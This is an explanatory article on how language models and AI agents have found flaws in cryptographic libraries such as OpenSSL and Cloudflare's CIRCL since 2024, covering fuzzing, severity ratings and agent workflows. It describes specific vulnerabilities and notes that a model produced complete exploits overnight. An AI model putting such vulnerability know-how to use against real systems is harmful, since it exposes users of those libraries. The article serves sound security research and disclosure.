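# AI-driven discovery of vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries since 2024

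## What does a cryptographic library contain, and how are its flaws found and rated?

A cryptographic library is shared code that applications call for encryption, digital signatures, certificates and secure connections. Few programmers write such code themselves, because mistakes are easy to make and hard to notice. Web servers, phones and operating systems instead rely on a small number of libraries, so a single flaw in one can expose many programs at once. The best known is OpenSSL, an open-source project written mostly in C. Others include BoringSSL, wolfSSL and GnuTLS.

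Since 2024, language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have been finding flaws in cryptographic libraries. At first they wrote test programs for a technique called fuzzing. Google announced in 2024 that one AI-written test had found a flaw in OpenSSL. More recently, the models have worked as agents, using tools to read code, run tests and act on the results. How much a flaw matters depends on where it is in the library, and the people who rate flaws do not always agree on how serious one is.

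### The layers of a library

OpenSSL's lowest layer consists of primitives, which are basic algorithms such as the AES cipher and elliptic-curve signatures. AES by itself encrypts a block of exactly 16 bytes with a secret key. Cipher modes such as GCM and OCB define how to apply it to a message of any length. Applications use primitives and modes through EVP, a programming interface whose functions work in much the same way whichever algorithm the caller picks.

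Much of the remaining code parses files and messages or runs the protocols that two computers use to set up a secure connection, and it involves little mathematics. *Vulnerabilities 3.5*, OpenSSL's list of flaws in that release series, has recent entries for both kinds of code.

| Name | What it is | A flaw from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ASN.1 | Abstract Syntax Notation One is a notation for describing data structures, with rules for writing them as bytes. | CVE-2026-34180: an element longer than 2 gigabytes can make the decoder read past its buffer. |
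| X.509 | X.509 is the standard format for certificates, which tie a public key to a name. | CVE-2026-35189: about 100 kilobytes of certificates can tie up several hundred megabytes of memory. |
| CMS | Cryptographic Message Syntax is a format for signed or encrypted messages, including secure email. | CVE-2026-63072: changing one byte of a valid message causes a write past the end of a buffer. |
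| PKCS#7 | Number 7 of the Public-Key Cryptography Standards is the older format from which CMS grew. | CVE-2026-45447: an empty list in a signed message makes OpenSSL free memory that the application still uses. |
| PKCS#12 | Number 12 of the same series is a file format that bundles a private key with its certificates. | CVE-2026-34181: a file can specify a one-byte key for its own integrity check, so one forgery in 256 succeeds. |
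| TLS | Transport Layer Security is the protocol that protects web traffic. | CVE-2026-35190: under one uncommon setting, a server reads past the end of a short list. |
| DTLS | Datagram TLS does the same job where packets may get lost or arrive out of order. | CVE-2026-84782: a message sent a second time can carry leftover memory to the other side. |
| QUIC | QUIC, whose name is not an abbreviation, is a newer transport protocol with TLS built in. | CVE-2026-18798: a malformed first packet makes a server free the same object twice. |

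Six of these eight are memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory that it should not. C does not check buffer bounds automatically, and this code handles untrusted input, often before checking any signature or password. The PKCS#12 entry is a cryptographic logic flaw, in which the code runs without a memory error but breaks a security property, here by accepting a forged file.

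### Authenticated encryption

Ordinary encryption hides a message but does not stop anyone from altering it on the way. Authenticated encryption does both. The sender supplies a secret key K, a nonce N (a value to use only once with that key), the plaintext P, and optional additional data A, such as a packet header, which stays readable but must arrive unchanged. Out come the ciphertext C and a short tag T, usually 16 bytes:

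Encrypt(K, N, A, P) = (C, T)

The receiver runs the reverse operation on K, N, A, C and T. It recomputes the tag and must reject the message if the result differs from T. This kind of encryption is usually abbreviated AEAD, for authenticated encryption with associated data. Programmers often write IV, for initialization vector, when they mean the nonce.

Security depends on using a fresh nonce for each message and on actually checking the tag. AES-GCM encrypts by combining the plaintext with a stream of bits that depends only on the key K and the nonce N. If two messages use the same nonce under the same key, their ciphertexts and plaintexts satisfy C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂, where ⊕ is bitwise exclusive-or. Anyone who has both ciphertexts and knows one plaintext can then compute the other without the key.

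The tag check failed in CVE-2026-45446. According to OpenSSL, its AES-GCM-SIV code computed the expected tag only when the caller passed in ciphertext. If an application skipped that step for an empty message, the expected tag kept its initial value of all zeros. An attacker without the key could therefore send any additional data with a tag of sixteen zero bytes, and the function would return success.

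### Fuzzing

Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes or other detectable faults. A library does not run by itself, so the tester first writes a fuzz target, or harness, a small program that passes bytes from the fuzzer to one part of the library, such as the certificate parser.

The fuzzer starts from a few sample inputs. It flips bits, deletes or repeats stretches of bytes, splices two inputs together, and runs the target on each result, often thousands of times a second. Counters added by the compiler record which branches each run takes. The fuzzer keeps any input that reaches a new branch and mutates it further, and it discards most of the others. This coverage feedback lets it get past one format check after another without a description of the format. But even with this feedback, random changes will almost never produce a valid 16-byte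 authentication tag, so the fuzzer will almost never reach code that runs only after a tag check unless the fuzz target builds valid messages or disables the check.

Many memory errors are hard to notice because they don't cause a crash. In an ordinary build, the TLS flaw in the table makes the server read a few bytes of neighbouring constant data and keep running. Testers therefore compile the library with a sanitizer, extra code that checks the program as it runs. AddressSanitizer, the most common one, puts forbidden zones around each piece of memory, keeps a map of which bytes are valid, and checks it before every read and write. It stops the program at the first bad access. OpenSSL notes that the TLS flaw can abort the process in a build with AddressSanitizer.

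A fuzzer can report only what its oracle, the check that tells it a result is wrong, detects. An oracle that relies on crashes and sanitizers misses the all-zeros forgery, which looks like a successful run. It also misses timing side channels, which leak secret data through how long an operation takes or which memory it touches. Slow memory leaks are hard to detect too. In CVE-2026-124709, a QUIC server keeps about 300 bytes for each stream that a client opens and resets in a certain order. A fuzzer that raises an alarm at 2 gigabytes, a common setting, would need about seven million such streams in one run to detect the leak. A fuzzing campaign that limits inputs to kilobytes for speed will also never test a 2-gigabyte ASN.1 element.

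Testers can use better oracles, such as feeding the same input to two libraries and comparing the outputs, or writing a target that encrypts an empty message, replaces the tag with zeros and checks that the library rejects the result. That target would have caught CVE-2026-45446, but someone has to think of the rule before writing a test for it.

Coverage figures can mislead in a similar way, because running every line once does not test every combination of settings and internal states in which those lines can run. Google describes a new fuzz target that exposed a flaw in cJSON, a small data-parsing library, in a function that already had its own human-written target.

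### Proofs and their boundary

Formal verification uses a machine-checked proof to show that code satisfies a precise specification for all possible inputs, whereas testing checks only a sample of them. For cryptographic code, the proof usually concerns three properties.

- **Memory safety:** every read and write stays inside memory that the program may use at that moment.
- **Functional correctness:** for every permitted input x, code(x) = spec(x), where the specification is a mathematical description of the algorithm.
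- **Secret independence:** running time does not depend on secrets. In the usual model, two runs with the same public inputs and different secrets must take the same branches and touch the same memory addresses in the same order.

Code can produce correct signatures and still leak secret information through its running time. In CVE-2026-54872, OpenSSL's general-purpose elliptic-curve code prepared a secret number with arithmetic whose running time depended on that number. The leak is very small, but OpenSSL warns that an attacker who times enough signatures may recover the private key.

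Nobody has proved a whole library of OpenSSL's size correct. Proofs cover selected functions, mostly primitives, and the verification boundary separates that code from the code people trust without proof. The parsers, the calling code and the processor are usually trusted without proof, and often the compiler is too. The specification must also be trusted, since code can be proved to match a specification that is itself wrong. CVE-2026-45445, for example, was a flaw in calling code. One EVP function never passed the application's nonce to the AES-OCB code, so every message under a given key used the same nonce. Even a valid proof that the OCB code computes OCB correctly for whatever nonce it receives would not have protected those messages.

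US government users need cryptography validated under Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140, so OpenSSL keeps the relevant algorithms in a separate module. Validation involves laboratory testing and review, but no proof that the code is correct. Most OpenSSL advisories report flaws outside this module, because parsers and protocols are outside it, but some flaws do occur inside. For example, CVE-2026-42770, a faulty check on another party's key in Diffie–Hellman key exchange, affects several versions of the module.

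### From report to CVE

A CVE is the public identifier of one acknowledged vulnerability. Under OpenSSL's *Security Policy*, a finder emails the project about each issue separately, and a response team decides whether it is a vulnerability. The team excludes attacks from the same physical machine, measurements of power consumption, hardware faults, crashes that affect only the command-line tool, and misuse of functions that were not meant to handle data from an attacker. OpenSSL may fix these problems, but it does not issue CVEs for them. Before it wrote these exclusions down, it sometimes did issue CVEs for such problems, so CVE counts from different years are not fully comparable.

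OpenSSL itself assigns CVE numbers to accepted issues. It followed the usual sequence for the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-31789* (2026), reserving the number on 9 March 2026 and publishing the record on 7 April, the day of its advisory. The record included a description, the affected versions, links to the fixes and a severity of Low.

OpenSSL has four severity levels. It started with three and added the highest, Critical, in 2015 because it had found that High covered too wide a range (OpenSSL, *New severity level, "Critical"*, 2015).

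| Level | Typical case | What OpenSSL does |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Common configurations, with likely exploitation, such as remote theft of a server's private key | Keeps it private and releases new versions as soon as possible |
| High | Less common configurations, or less likely exploitation | Keeps it private, if possible for no more than a month, and releases new versions |
| Moderate | Denial of service only, or a flaw in a less common protocol | Keeps it private until the next scheduled release |
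| Low | Several unlikely conditions must coincide, or only the command-line tool is at risk | Fixes it in public and ships the fix in the next scheduled release |

At every level the project weighs how likely it is that real applications use the library in a vulnerable way.

### Why the severity scales disagree

Security scanners and many companies go by a number instead, the score of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. A US non-profit, FIRST, maintains it. Analysts choose values for how an attacker reaches the flaw (AV), how complex the attack is (AC), what privileges it needs (PR) and whether a user has to take part (UI), and then for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability (C, I, A). In version 3.1, for a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable component, the base score is the sum of two parts, capped at 10 and rounded up to one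 decimal:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

A CVSS score does not account for the share of installations that are vulnerable. If an attack needs a particular configuration, FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) tells analysts to assume that configuration, provided it is reasonable. Because analysts cannot know all the ways a library is used, FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) recommends scoring its flaws for the reasonable worst case.

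Ratings of the same flaw can differ widely, as they do for CVE-2026-31789. When OpenSSL converts a certificate field to hexadecimal text, it multiplies the field's length by three to size the buffer. On a 32-bit machine, that product can overflow, making the buffer far too small, and the program then writes past its end. The OpenSSL project rated the flaw Low because an attack needs a certificate of more than a gigabyte and a 32-bit program that prints or logs it. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-31789* lists a score of 9.8 (Critical) from NIST, the US standards institute. It also lists an estimated probability of 0.00007, or about one in 14,000, that anyone will exploit the flaw.

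The choice of scale explains only part of that gap. OSV's *UBUNTU-CVE-2026-31789* (2026) reproduces the values behind the 9.8, which describe an easy attack over the network, with no user involved and high losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The resulting scores for impact (5.87) and exploitability (3.89) add up to 9.76, or 9.8 after rounding. The US cybersecurity agency CISA scored the same flaw as a difficult local attack that needs a user's help, and rated only the loss of availability as high. Its scores of 4.70 and 1.05 add up to 5.75, or 5.8 after rounding. CISA's reading is more plausible because OpenSSL limits the certificates it accepts from a TLS peer to about 100 kilobytes, roughly a ten-thousandth of what this attack needs. *CVE-2026-31789* (2026), from the Linux distributor Ubuntu, gives the flaw low priority because OpenSSL's developers did.

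Scorers also make plain mistakes. CVE-2026-28386 is an out-of-bounds read of up to 15 bytes in one AES mode on certain processors. According to OpenSSL's description, reproduced in NVD's *CVE-2026-28386 Detail*, the read discloses no data because the extra bytes never reach the output. Yet in the CVE Program's *Out-of-bounds Read in AES-CFB-128 on X86-64 with AVX-512 Support* (2026), CISA rated the loss of confidentiality as high and gave the flaw a score of 9.1. Changing that rating to none lowers the score to 7.5, which is still High.

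In June 2026 Tomáš Mráz, the OpenSSL Foundation's technology chief, added a paragraph to OpenSSL's security policy on the discrepancy between its severity ratings and CVSS scores, in *Address some of the issues with the security policy* (2026). According to the policy, OpenSSL does not use CVSS because the score does not fully account for how likely a configuration is to be affected. The two scales sometimes agree. OpenSSL rated CVE-2025-15467, a buffer overflow in its CMS parser, High, and the CVE Program's *Stack buffer overflow in CMS (Auth)EnvelopedData parsing* lists a score of 8.8, which is also High.

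OpenSSL's Low rating also has a weakness, because it depends on what OpenSSL's developers know about other people's software. CVE-2026-42768 can let an attacker decrypt or sign messages with a victim's private RSA key if an application reveals enough about why a decryption failed. OpenSSL rated it Low because it knew of no application that reveals this remotely and thought it very unlikely that one exists. The rating would be badly wrong for an in-house program that does. FIRST asks for a new score for each product that uses a library, so a program that never calls the faulty function scores 0.

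## How did a machine-written fuzz target find a twenty-year-old flaw in OpenSSL?

Since 2016 Google has run OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects. Maintainers usually write the fuzz targets, and Google supplies the computers. By 2023 the service had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that developers then fixed, but on average its targets reached only about 30% of a project's code, according to Google (2023). More targets would reach more code, but people, often volunteers, have to write each one by hand.

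In August 2023 Google announced an experiment in which a language model wrote fuzz targets. A tool called Fuzz Introspector picked out code that existing targets barely covered. Google's framework put that code into a prompt with some information about the project, and the model wrote a target. If the target failed to compile, the framework sent the errors back to the model for another attempt. Otherwise, it ran the target and checked whether the target reached any new code.

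The first targets the model wrote did not compile. After several rounds of prompt revisions, coverage rose by 1.5% to 31% across projects, and tinyxml2, a small XML parser, went from 38% to 69% of its lines. For OpenSSL, the model wrote a target that rediscovered CVE-2022-3602 in code that no target had reached before. That flaw was already public, so the result showed only that a machine-written target could reach it.

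By the time Google (2024) released the framework as open source in January 2024, it had tried the method on more than 300 C and C++ projects and raised coverage in 160 of them. The new targets had also exposed flaws in cJSON and libplist, which OSS-Fuzz had already tested for years. In November, Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) reported 26 vulnerabilities from targets that AI had written or improved, including CVE-2024-9143 in OpenSSL.

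### What the model did and what people still did

Google divides the work on a fuzz target into five steps. The model could handle two of them in August 2023 and four by November 2024.

| Step | Google's example | Could the model do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a target | The prompt holds the source code of a base64 decoder and of the functions that call it. | Yes, from August 2023 |
| Fix compilation errors | The model receives the compiler's messages, for instance about a type that does not exist. | Yes, from August 2023 |
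| Run the target briefly and fix its faults | A target for the SQLite database opened a table that did not exist, and the model added a command to create it. | Yes, by November 2024 |
| Run it for longer and triage the crashes | A target for the compression library Snappy crashed, and the model correctly blamed the target, which had freed its data too early. | Yes, by November 2024, but people still reviewed the results |
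| Repair the flaw | None | Not yet |

In a separate experiment, Google had used a model to write patches that fixed 15% of the bugs attempted. In November 2024, Google had no results to share on adding automated patching to the fuzzing workflow.

Google credits the progress to two improvements. First, it gave the model better context. A model that has not seen a type's definition tends to invent one, so Google built an index of OSS-Fuzz projects and used it to add definitions, cross-references and existing unit tests to the prompts. Second, it had the model write a target, try it, revise it and examine the crashes, as a developer would. Google does not report how much each improvement contributed.

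By November 2024 the method had raised coverage in 272 projects, up from 160 in January, and its targets had reached over 370,000 lines of code that earlier ones had not. Google reported that one project went from 77 covered lines to 5,434. According to the framework's documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *oss-fuzz-gen*, this was oneDNN, a library for neural networks. The older targets had compiled only 210 lines of it in total, so much of oneDNN's gain came from building parts they had left out.

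It is not clear which model wrote the fuzz target. Google's announcement calls it only an "LLM", and the documentation for the OpenSSL finding lists the model as "Vertex AI", which is a Google cloud platform that offers many models. The framework supported several, including Gemini 1.5 and an older model called code-bison.

### The field polynomial

Elliptic-curve cryptography works with points whose coordinates belong to a finite field, a finite set of values that can be added, subtracted, multiplied and divided. On most curves in use today, the coordinates are integers modulo a large prime. A binary-field curve instead takes its coordinates from the field GF(2^m), and its points (x, y) satisfy

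y² + xy = x³ + ax² + b

Each element of GF(2^m) is a string of m bits that represents a polynomial with coefficients 0 or 1. In GF(2^3), for example, 110 represents t² + t. Addition is exclusive-or. Multiplication can produce a polynomial too long for m bits, so the library divides the product by a fixed polynomial of degree m, called the field polynomial, and keeps the remainder.

If the field polynomial is t³ + t + 1, dividing by it and keeping the remainder has the same effect as treating it as zero. This gives t³ = t + 1, because plus and minus are the same when coefficients are bits. The library can therefore reduce t⁴, which is t · t³, to t² + t. In general, it removes each bit that is too high and flips the lower bits determined by the field polynomial.

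To do this quickly, OpenSSL first converts the field polynomial into a list of exponents, here 3, 1, 0. The reduction code goes through the list and stops when it reaches 0, the exponent of the constant term. Dukhovni (2024) explains in the commit message for his fix, *Harden BN_GF2m_poly2arr against misuse*, that the code relied on that 0 being there and that the functions that called it never checked for it.

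A test that Dukhovni added illustrates the flaw with the number 0xf2, or 11110010 in binary, which stands for t⁷ + t⁶ + t⁵ + t⁴ + t. Its list of exponents is 7, 6, 5, 4, 1, followed by −1 as an end marker. Because the list contains no 0, the old reduction loop would run past the marker and treat whatever lay in memory after it as more exponents. The loop uses each exponent to choose which part of the number being reduced to change, so it could also write outside that number's memory.

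No legitimate curve uses a polynomial without a constant term, because such a polynomial is divisible by t and a field polynomial must not have any smaller factors. Written as a binary number, a polynomial without a constant term is even, so the fix mainly changes one check, which used to reject only zero and now rejects every even number. Dukhovni also limited the degree so that an enormous polynomial cannot tie up the processor. The new check still accepts some invalid polynomials. For example, t⁴ + t² + 1 equals (t² + t + 1)² and so does not define a field, but it has a constant term and causes no memory error in this loop.

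The flaw was about as old as Google said. According to the header of *bn_gf2m.c*, Sun Microsystems contributed the code in 2002. Apple's source archive has a copy of OpenSSL 0.9.8, a release series that began in 2005. That copy contains the same loop, which stops only at 0.

The model wrote a program that passed generated data to this part of OpenSSL, and the fuzzer then produced the malformed value. Google's account contains no evidence that the model identified the missing check, and it did not need to. The hard part was having a target for this code. Once a target lets the fuzzer choose the polynomial freely, bad values are common. OpenSSL's curve code supports only polynomials with three or five terms, and 56 of the 256 possible values of a single byte have three or five terms but no constant term. The fuzzer would also need to supply a number large enough to require reduction, which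 is not hard.

### How serious was it?

OpenSSL (2024) rated the flaw Low in its advisory of 16 October 2024, a month after Google's report. The flaw could cause a crash and perhaps remote code execution, in which an attacker runs their own code on the victim's machine. But an application was at risk only if it took a field polynomial from an untrusted source and passed it to low-level functions such as EC_GROUP_new_curve_GF2m().

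Ordinary certificates cannot deliver the malformed value. Most identify a standard curve by name and do not include a polynomial. A certificate can also spell out the curve's parameters. The internet standard for such certificates forbids this, but OpenSSL decodes the certificate before it enforces the rule. Even then, the parameters are encoded in a format called X9.62, which lists only the degree and the middle exponents for the polynomials that OpenSSL supports. The constant term is always present, so an attacker cannot omit it. OpenSSL knew of no protocol that used a riskier encoding, and its FIPS modules were not affected.

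Some press accounts made the flaw sound worse than OpenSSL's rating did. TechRadar's *Google's AI-powered bug hunting tool finds a host of concerning open source* called it "medium-severity", and the security company ReversingLabs called it critical. TechRadar's term may come from the CVSS score of 4.3 (Medium) listed in Intruder's *CVE-2024-9143*. Oddly, that score assumes no loss of availability, although OpenSSL's advisory lists a crash as a possible result. "Critical" may be a misreading of Google's announcement, which used the word to describe the OpenSSL library, not the flaw. OpenSSL's rating is the best supported of the three because it rests on an analysis of how the bad value could arrive.

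### Could the older targets have found it?

Google wrote that existing human-written targets could not have found the flaw. This is very likely true of targets that parse certificates, because they receive curve parameters in X9.62 format and so would never produce the bad polynomial, however long they ran. A 2026 copy of OpenSSL's fuzz directory lists targets for certificates, encoded keys, TLS, QUIC and large-number arithmetic, but none named for elliptic-curve groups or binary fields.

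However, file names are limited evidence. One target in the directory, provider, tests many algorithms through a general interface, and readers cannot tell from its name every function it can reach. Google did not publish an experiment that ruled out each older target. It did have indirect evidence, because the projects in which it found the 26 flaws had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours.

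Google's statement also applies only to the fuzz targets that existed at the time. A person who knew OpenSSL could have written a target for the same functions, and Dukhovni notes that someone had earlier reported a closely related issue. The model reduced the effort needed to test obscure code that no one had got round to testing.

### How covered code can still hide a flaw

In OpenSSL, the existing targets had probably never reached the faulty case. cJSON, a library that reads the common text format JSON, is a more troubling example because fuzzing had been running its faulty function for years. According to Debian's entry for the flaw, *CVE-2023-53154*, the function `parse_string` can read past the end of its buffer when an application calls `cJSON_ParseWithLength` on the incomplete text `{"1":1,`.

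After the comma, the parser reads the next byte to check for the quotation mark that opens another key. Text in C normally ends with a zero byte, so if the text stops at the comma, the parser usually finds that zero and reports an error. But cJSON_ParseWithLength accepts text without a final zero, in which case the next byte lies outside the buffer.

The human-written target, in Debian's *cjson_read_fuzzer.c*, could not trigger this flaw. It discards every input that does not end in a zero byte, then calls a different function, cJSON_ParseWithOpts, which expects that zero. Even if the fuzzer ran every line of parse_string millions of times, the dangerous read would always land on a valid byte. A coverage report would still mark every line as tested, because line coverage does not measure how the caller prepared the memory, and the flaw depended on that.

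This flaw was minor, and cert.dk's *GHSA-8h4w-44qv-79mq* (2025) rates it Low. But later work on cJSON suggests that much more remained to be tested. *Additional cJSON OSS-Fuzz Harnesses*, which does not mention AI, proposes seven more fuzz targets and reports that they raised line coverage of the main source file from 42.93% to 80.32%. The new targets produced no confirmed crash.

In July 2026 a researcher nevertheless published 33 security issues in cJSON, found with a mix of AI, manual fuzzing and review. *Re* (Funk, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, quotes the announcement. The first 13 issues are memory-safety flaws and a denial of service. Most of the others make the library silently lose data or change the wrong part of it, which sanitizers do not detect. The two results are not directly comparable, because the 33 issues also involve a second source file that the coverage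 figures leave out, and other people had already reported several of them. Still, high coverage and a clean run did not mean the library was sound.

### AI-written targets in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, the documentation for Google's framework listed 30 bugs, only four more than the 26 vulnerabilities reported in November 2024. The list includes the project name for 23 of the 30 bugs, and OpenSSL is the only cryptographic library among those projects. All 23 are memory errors, as expected when fuzzing relies on sanitizers to detect bugs.

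The main obstacle had become false crashes rather than getting a target to compile. A model can write a target that compiles, reaches a lot of code and then crashes because it breaks one of the library's rules, for example by using an object after freeing it. The crash looks like a real bug in the library, so somebody has to investigate it. *SAFuzz* (2026) notes that Google's framework often produces false crashes because its targets get the limits on valid input wrong.

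The share of reported crashes that are false depends heavily on the system. In *FuzzAgent* (2026), which compares several AI systems for fuzzing libraries, between 94% and more than 99% of the crashes that three earlier systems reported were false. FuzzAgent uses a separate agent to check each crash against the library's documentation, and its rate was about 20%. The researchers rejected 20 of its 128 candidates when they tried to reproduce them and dropped six more after hearing from maintainers. Maintainers have acknowledged or fixed 90 of the remaining 102 bugs. In 12 of the 20 rejected cases, the agent had failed to find the rule that its fuzz target broke. A different model, GLM-5.2, classified 14 of the same 20 cases correctly, so better models should lower the rate further.

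There have been fewer results for cryptographic software. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) reports that fuzz targets generated by its system, HarnessAgent, exposed heap buffer overflows in several projects, including libssh, a library for the encrypted remote-login protocol SSH. Developers have fixed most of the overflows.

The most interesting result for OpenSSL came from repairing an old target. Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, built a system called QuartetFuzz that checks a target before any long fuzzing run. It applies four rules:

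- The target must not contain bugs of its own.
- It must call the library's functions in a valid order, with valid arguments.
- It should use public functions, because a crash that needs internal ones may be impossible in a real application.
- It should reach code in which a memory error could plausibly occur.

CVE-2024-9143 meets the third rule because the affected curve functions are public, although few applications have a reason to pass them an untrusted polynomial.

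To check a target against the first two rules, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the target and the library's source, picks the rules the target seems most likely to break, and writes inputs meant to expose each violation. Sheng and colleagues ran this check on 586 targets from 70 projects that OSS-Fuzz already used. Their system found 53 with defects, and maintainers confirmed 45 and fixed 35. Some targets had been testing almost nothing. Repairing one for OpenSSL's QUIC server increased its coverage by 65.7%.

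Another OpenSSL target called the library's functions in the wrong order. Once the order was corrected, the target exposed a read past the end of a stack buffer in OpenSSL's code for DES, an old cipher. The bug was more than 25 years old, and the error in the target had kept fuzzing from finding it. OpenSSL has since fixed the bug.

QuartetFuzz also writes new targets. These led to 42 bug reports across 23 projects, and maintainers confirmed or fixed 29 of them and rejected two. The low rejection rate matters because maintainers have become wary. When Sheng and colleagues offered 50 OSS-Fuzz projects AI-written targets and bug reports, more than half never replied. Those that did worried mainly about false alarms, which earlier automated tools had sent them in large numbers.

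## How do AI agents find flaws by reading code?

Many flaws in cryptographic code have no effect that a fuzzer's oracle can detect, so researchers now also use AI agents. These agents look for flaws by reading the code and use the result of each test to decide what to try next.

The setup can be very simple. Anthropic put a program and its source code in a container without internet access and gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model it introduced in April 2026, a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to check for possible flaws, and reported either a bug or that it had found none. Anthropic says that engineers with no security training asked the model to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete exploit by morning.

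### The steps of a hunt

*AI meets Cryptography 1*, by the security firm zkSecurity, describes what the firm's AI tools found in CIRCL, Cloudflare's library of experimental cryptography. One of those flaws illustrates the steps.

The first step is to choose a component, because a library is usually too large for a model to read closely all at once. In the Mythos work, Anthropic had Claude rate every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, then started with the highest-rated files. In the CIRCL example, the component checks proofs that two numbers, gˣ and hˣ, come from raising g and h to the same secret exponent x.

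The agent then uses the component's documentation, a standard or the code itself to work out what the component should guarantee. Here, the checker should accept proofs of true statements and reject proofs of false ones. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent built around this step. That agent infers properties that Python code should have, writes tests for them and runs the tests on generated inputs.

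Next, the agent traces the data an attacker controls. An attacker can send any proof, so every field in it is untrusted. CIRCL's checker relies on a challenge, a number that a cheating prover must not be able to guess. The checker took the length of that challenge from SecParam, a field in the proof.

This leads to a suspicion that an attacker could forge proofs by setting SecParam to a low value. If SecParam is 1, the challenge is a single bit and a forged proof passes about half the time. With 8 bits, a forgery takes about 256 attempts. Suspicions can also come from a project's history. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 looked at past fixes to find similar bugs that nobody had repaired.

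The agent then tests its suspicion. For a memory-safety flaw, it can write an input that crashes a sanitizer-enabled build. A cryptographic logic flaw needs a different test, such as one that forges a proof of a false statement and fails if the checker accepts it. When the correct behaviour is unclear, the agent can consult the standard or compare how another library handles the same input.

Many suspected flaws are not real, for example because another function already checks the data. Some systems have a second model review each finding, and others have people do it. After the property-testing agent reported hundreds of possible bugs in Python libraries such as NumPy, researchers at Anthropic reviewed each one to avoid burdening the maintainers.

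Finally, the agent can propose a fix. In CIRCL, the fix removed SecParam from the proof and required the code calling the checker to supply it. In practice, the process is less orderly, because an agent that fails to confirm a suspicion goes back to reading the code.

### The CIRCL experiment

zkSecurity scanned several open-source cryptography projects in two ways. In one, a model received only a simple prompt. In the other, it also received "skills", which are written guidance from the firm's experts. Where these scans found real vulnerabilities in an important project, the firm also ran zkao, an auditing agent that it is developing as a product. On CIRCL, the work led to seven confirmed bugs, all since fixed.

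| Flaw | Found by | AI's rating | Cloudflare's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold RSA computes key shares from rounded numbers | Opus 4.6 with guidance | Critical | Low |
| A proof sets the length of its own challenge | Opus 4.6 with guidance | High | Low |
| A check on combined BLS signatures allows repeated messages, which makes forgery possible | Opus 4.6 with guidance | Medium | High |
| A valid proof also passes for a false statement with one sign flipped | Opus 4.6 with guidance | High | Low |
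| HPKE, a public-key encryption scheme, accepts an empty pre-shared key in a mode that requires one | GPT-5.3 with guidance | Medium | Medium (someone had already reported it) |
| Threshold RSA combines signatures using integers that overflow or lose their fractions | Opus 4.6 with guidance | High | Medium |
| Attribute-based encryption ignores the access policy | zkao | Critical | Critical |

zkSecurity credits none of the seven bugs to the simple prompt, but it does not say what that prompt found, so the benefit of the guidance is unclear. The results also do not allow a fair comparison between zkao and the other two setups, because the firm ran zkao on CIRCL after confirming the first six bugs. The current version of zkao reproduces all seven.

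zkSecurity also gives no number for the CIRCL candidates it rejected, saying only that there were many candidates. Across more than 200 projects, it collected over a thousand, and checking them became its main bottleneck. Its staff chose the projects, wrote the guidance, validated each bug they reported, checked whether an attacker could exploit it and handled disclosure.

**Loss of precision.** Threshold RSA splits a signing key among n people so that any t of them can sign together. A dealer makes the key the constant term of a polynomial, f(x) = a₀ + a₁x + … + aₜ₋₁xᵗ⁻¹, and gives person x the share f(x). CIRCL stored the coefficients as exact integers but computed each power of x as a floating-point number, which has only 53 bits of precision. For example, 7¹⁹ is 11,398,895,185,373,143, and the nearest numbers this format can hold end in 142 and 144. With 100 people and a threshold of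 27, the code needs 100²⁶, which is also far too large for the 64-bit integer meant to hold the result.

A wrong power produces a wrong share, so signing can fail or the shares may not reconstruct the intended key. Cloudflare rated the bug Low because it considered the conditions unlikely. The fix uses exact integers throughout, as someone had suggested in a code comment.

One flaw broke access control in CIRCL's attribute-based encryption, which lets a sender encrypt a message under a policy such as "finance department AND based in the USA". Only someone whose key has both attributes should be able to decrypt the message. To enforce an AND, the code must split a secret s into two shares, a random r and s − r, so that neither is enough by itself. CIRCL generated r but set one share to 0 and overwrote the other with s − 0, which is the whole secret.

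CIRCL also uses an AND to combine every policy with a condition that every key satisfies. The code assigned the whole secret to that condition, so any key could decrypt any message. An ordinary test would not have caught this, because the two shares still added up to the secret and authorized users could still decrypt. The fix changes one line. According to zkSecurity, many models would detect the mistake but classify it as untidy code, whereas zkao identified the consequence.

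The AI tools were worse at judging severity. They rated four of the seven bugs higher than Cloudflare did and one lower. Cloudflare's bounty program considers whether a bug affects Cloudflare's own services, so its ratings are not a neutral standard. But Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* also reports overrated findings. Of the 27 Mythos findings it describes, 14 had the wrong severity, and 13 of those were rated too high.

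### Chai: comparing libraries with one another

Agents that read one library at a time have to decide for themselves what counts as wrong. *Chai* (Villa, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares libraries instead. It gives the same input to many implementations of one standard and looks for disagreements, a technique called differential testing. If one library accepts a certificate that the others reject, that library may well have a flaw.

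Chai covers 47 libraries: 13 for X.509 certificates, 23 for JSON Web Tokens (JWTs) and 11 for SAML. JWTs are signed strings that websites often use to recognize a logged-in user, and SAML is a message format for single sign-on.

An agent starts with a valid message and proposes changes to it, such as a different certificate issuer. Ordinary code applies the changes, then encodes and signs the result, so the same proposal always gives the same bytes. When the libraries give different results, Chai repeats the test, then removes the changes one by one to find the smallest set that still causes the difference.

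Without guidance, agents keep trying the best-known attacks. Chai therefore divides the search into many kinds of change and chooses among them with UCB1, a standard rule for dividing effort between options. In its usual form, UCB1 scores each option by its average yield so far plus √(2 ln N / n), where N is the total number of turns and n is the number given to that option. The second term grows while an option is neglected. Chai counts only new disagreements towards the yield.

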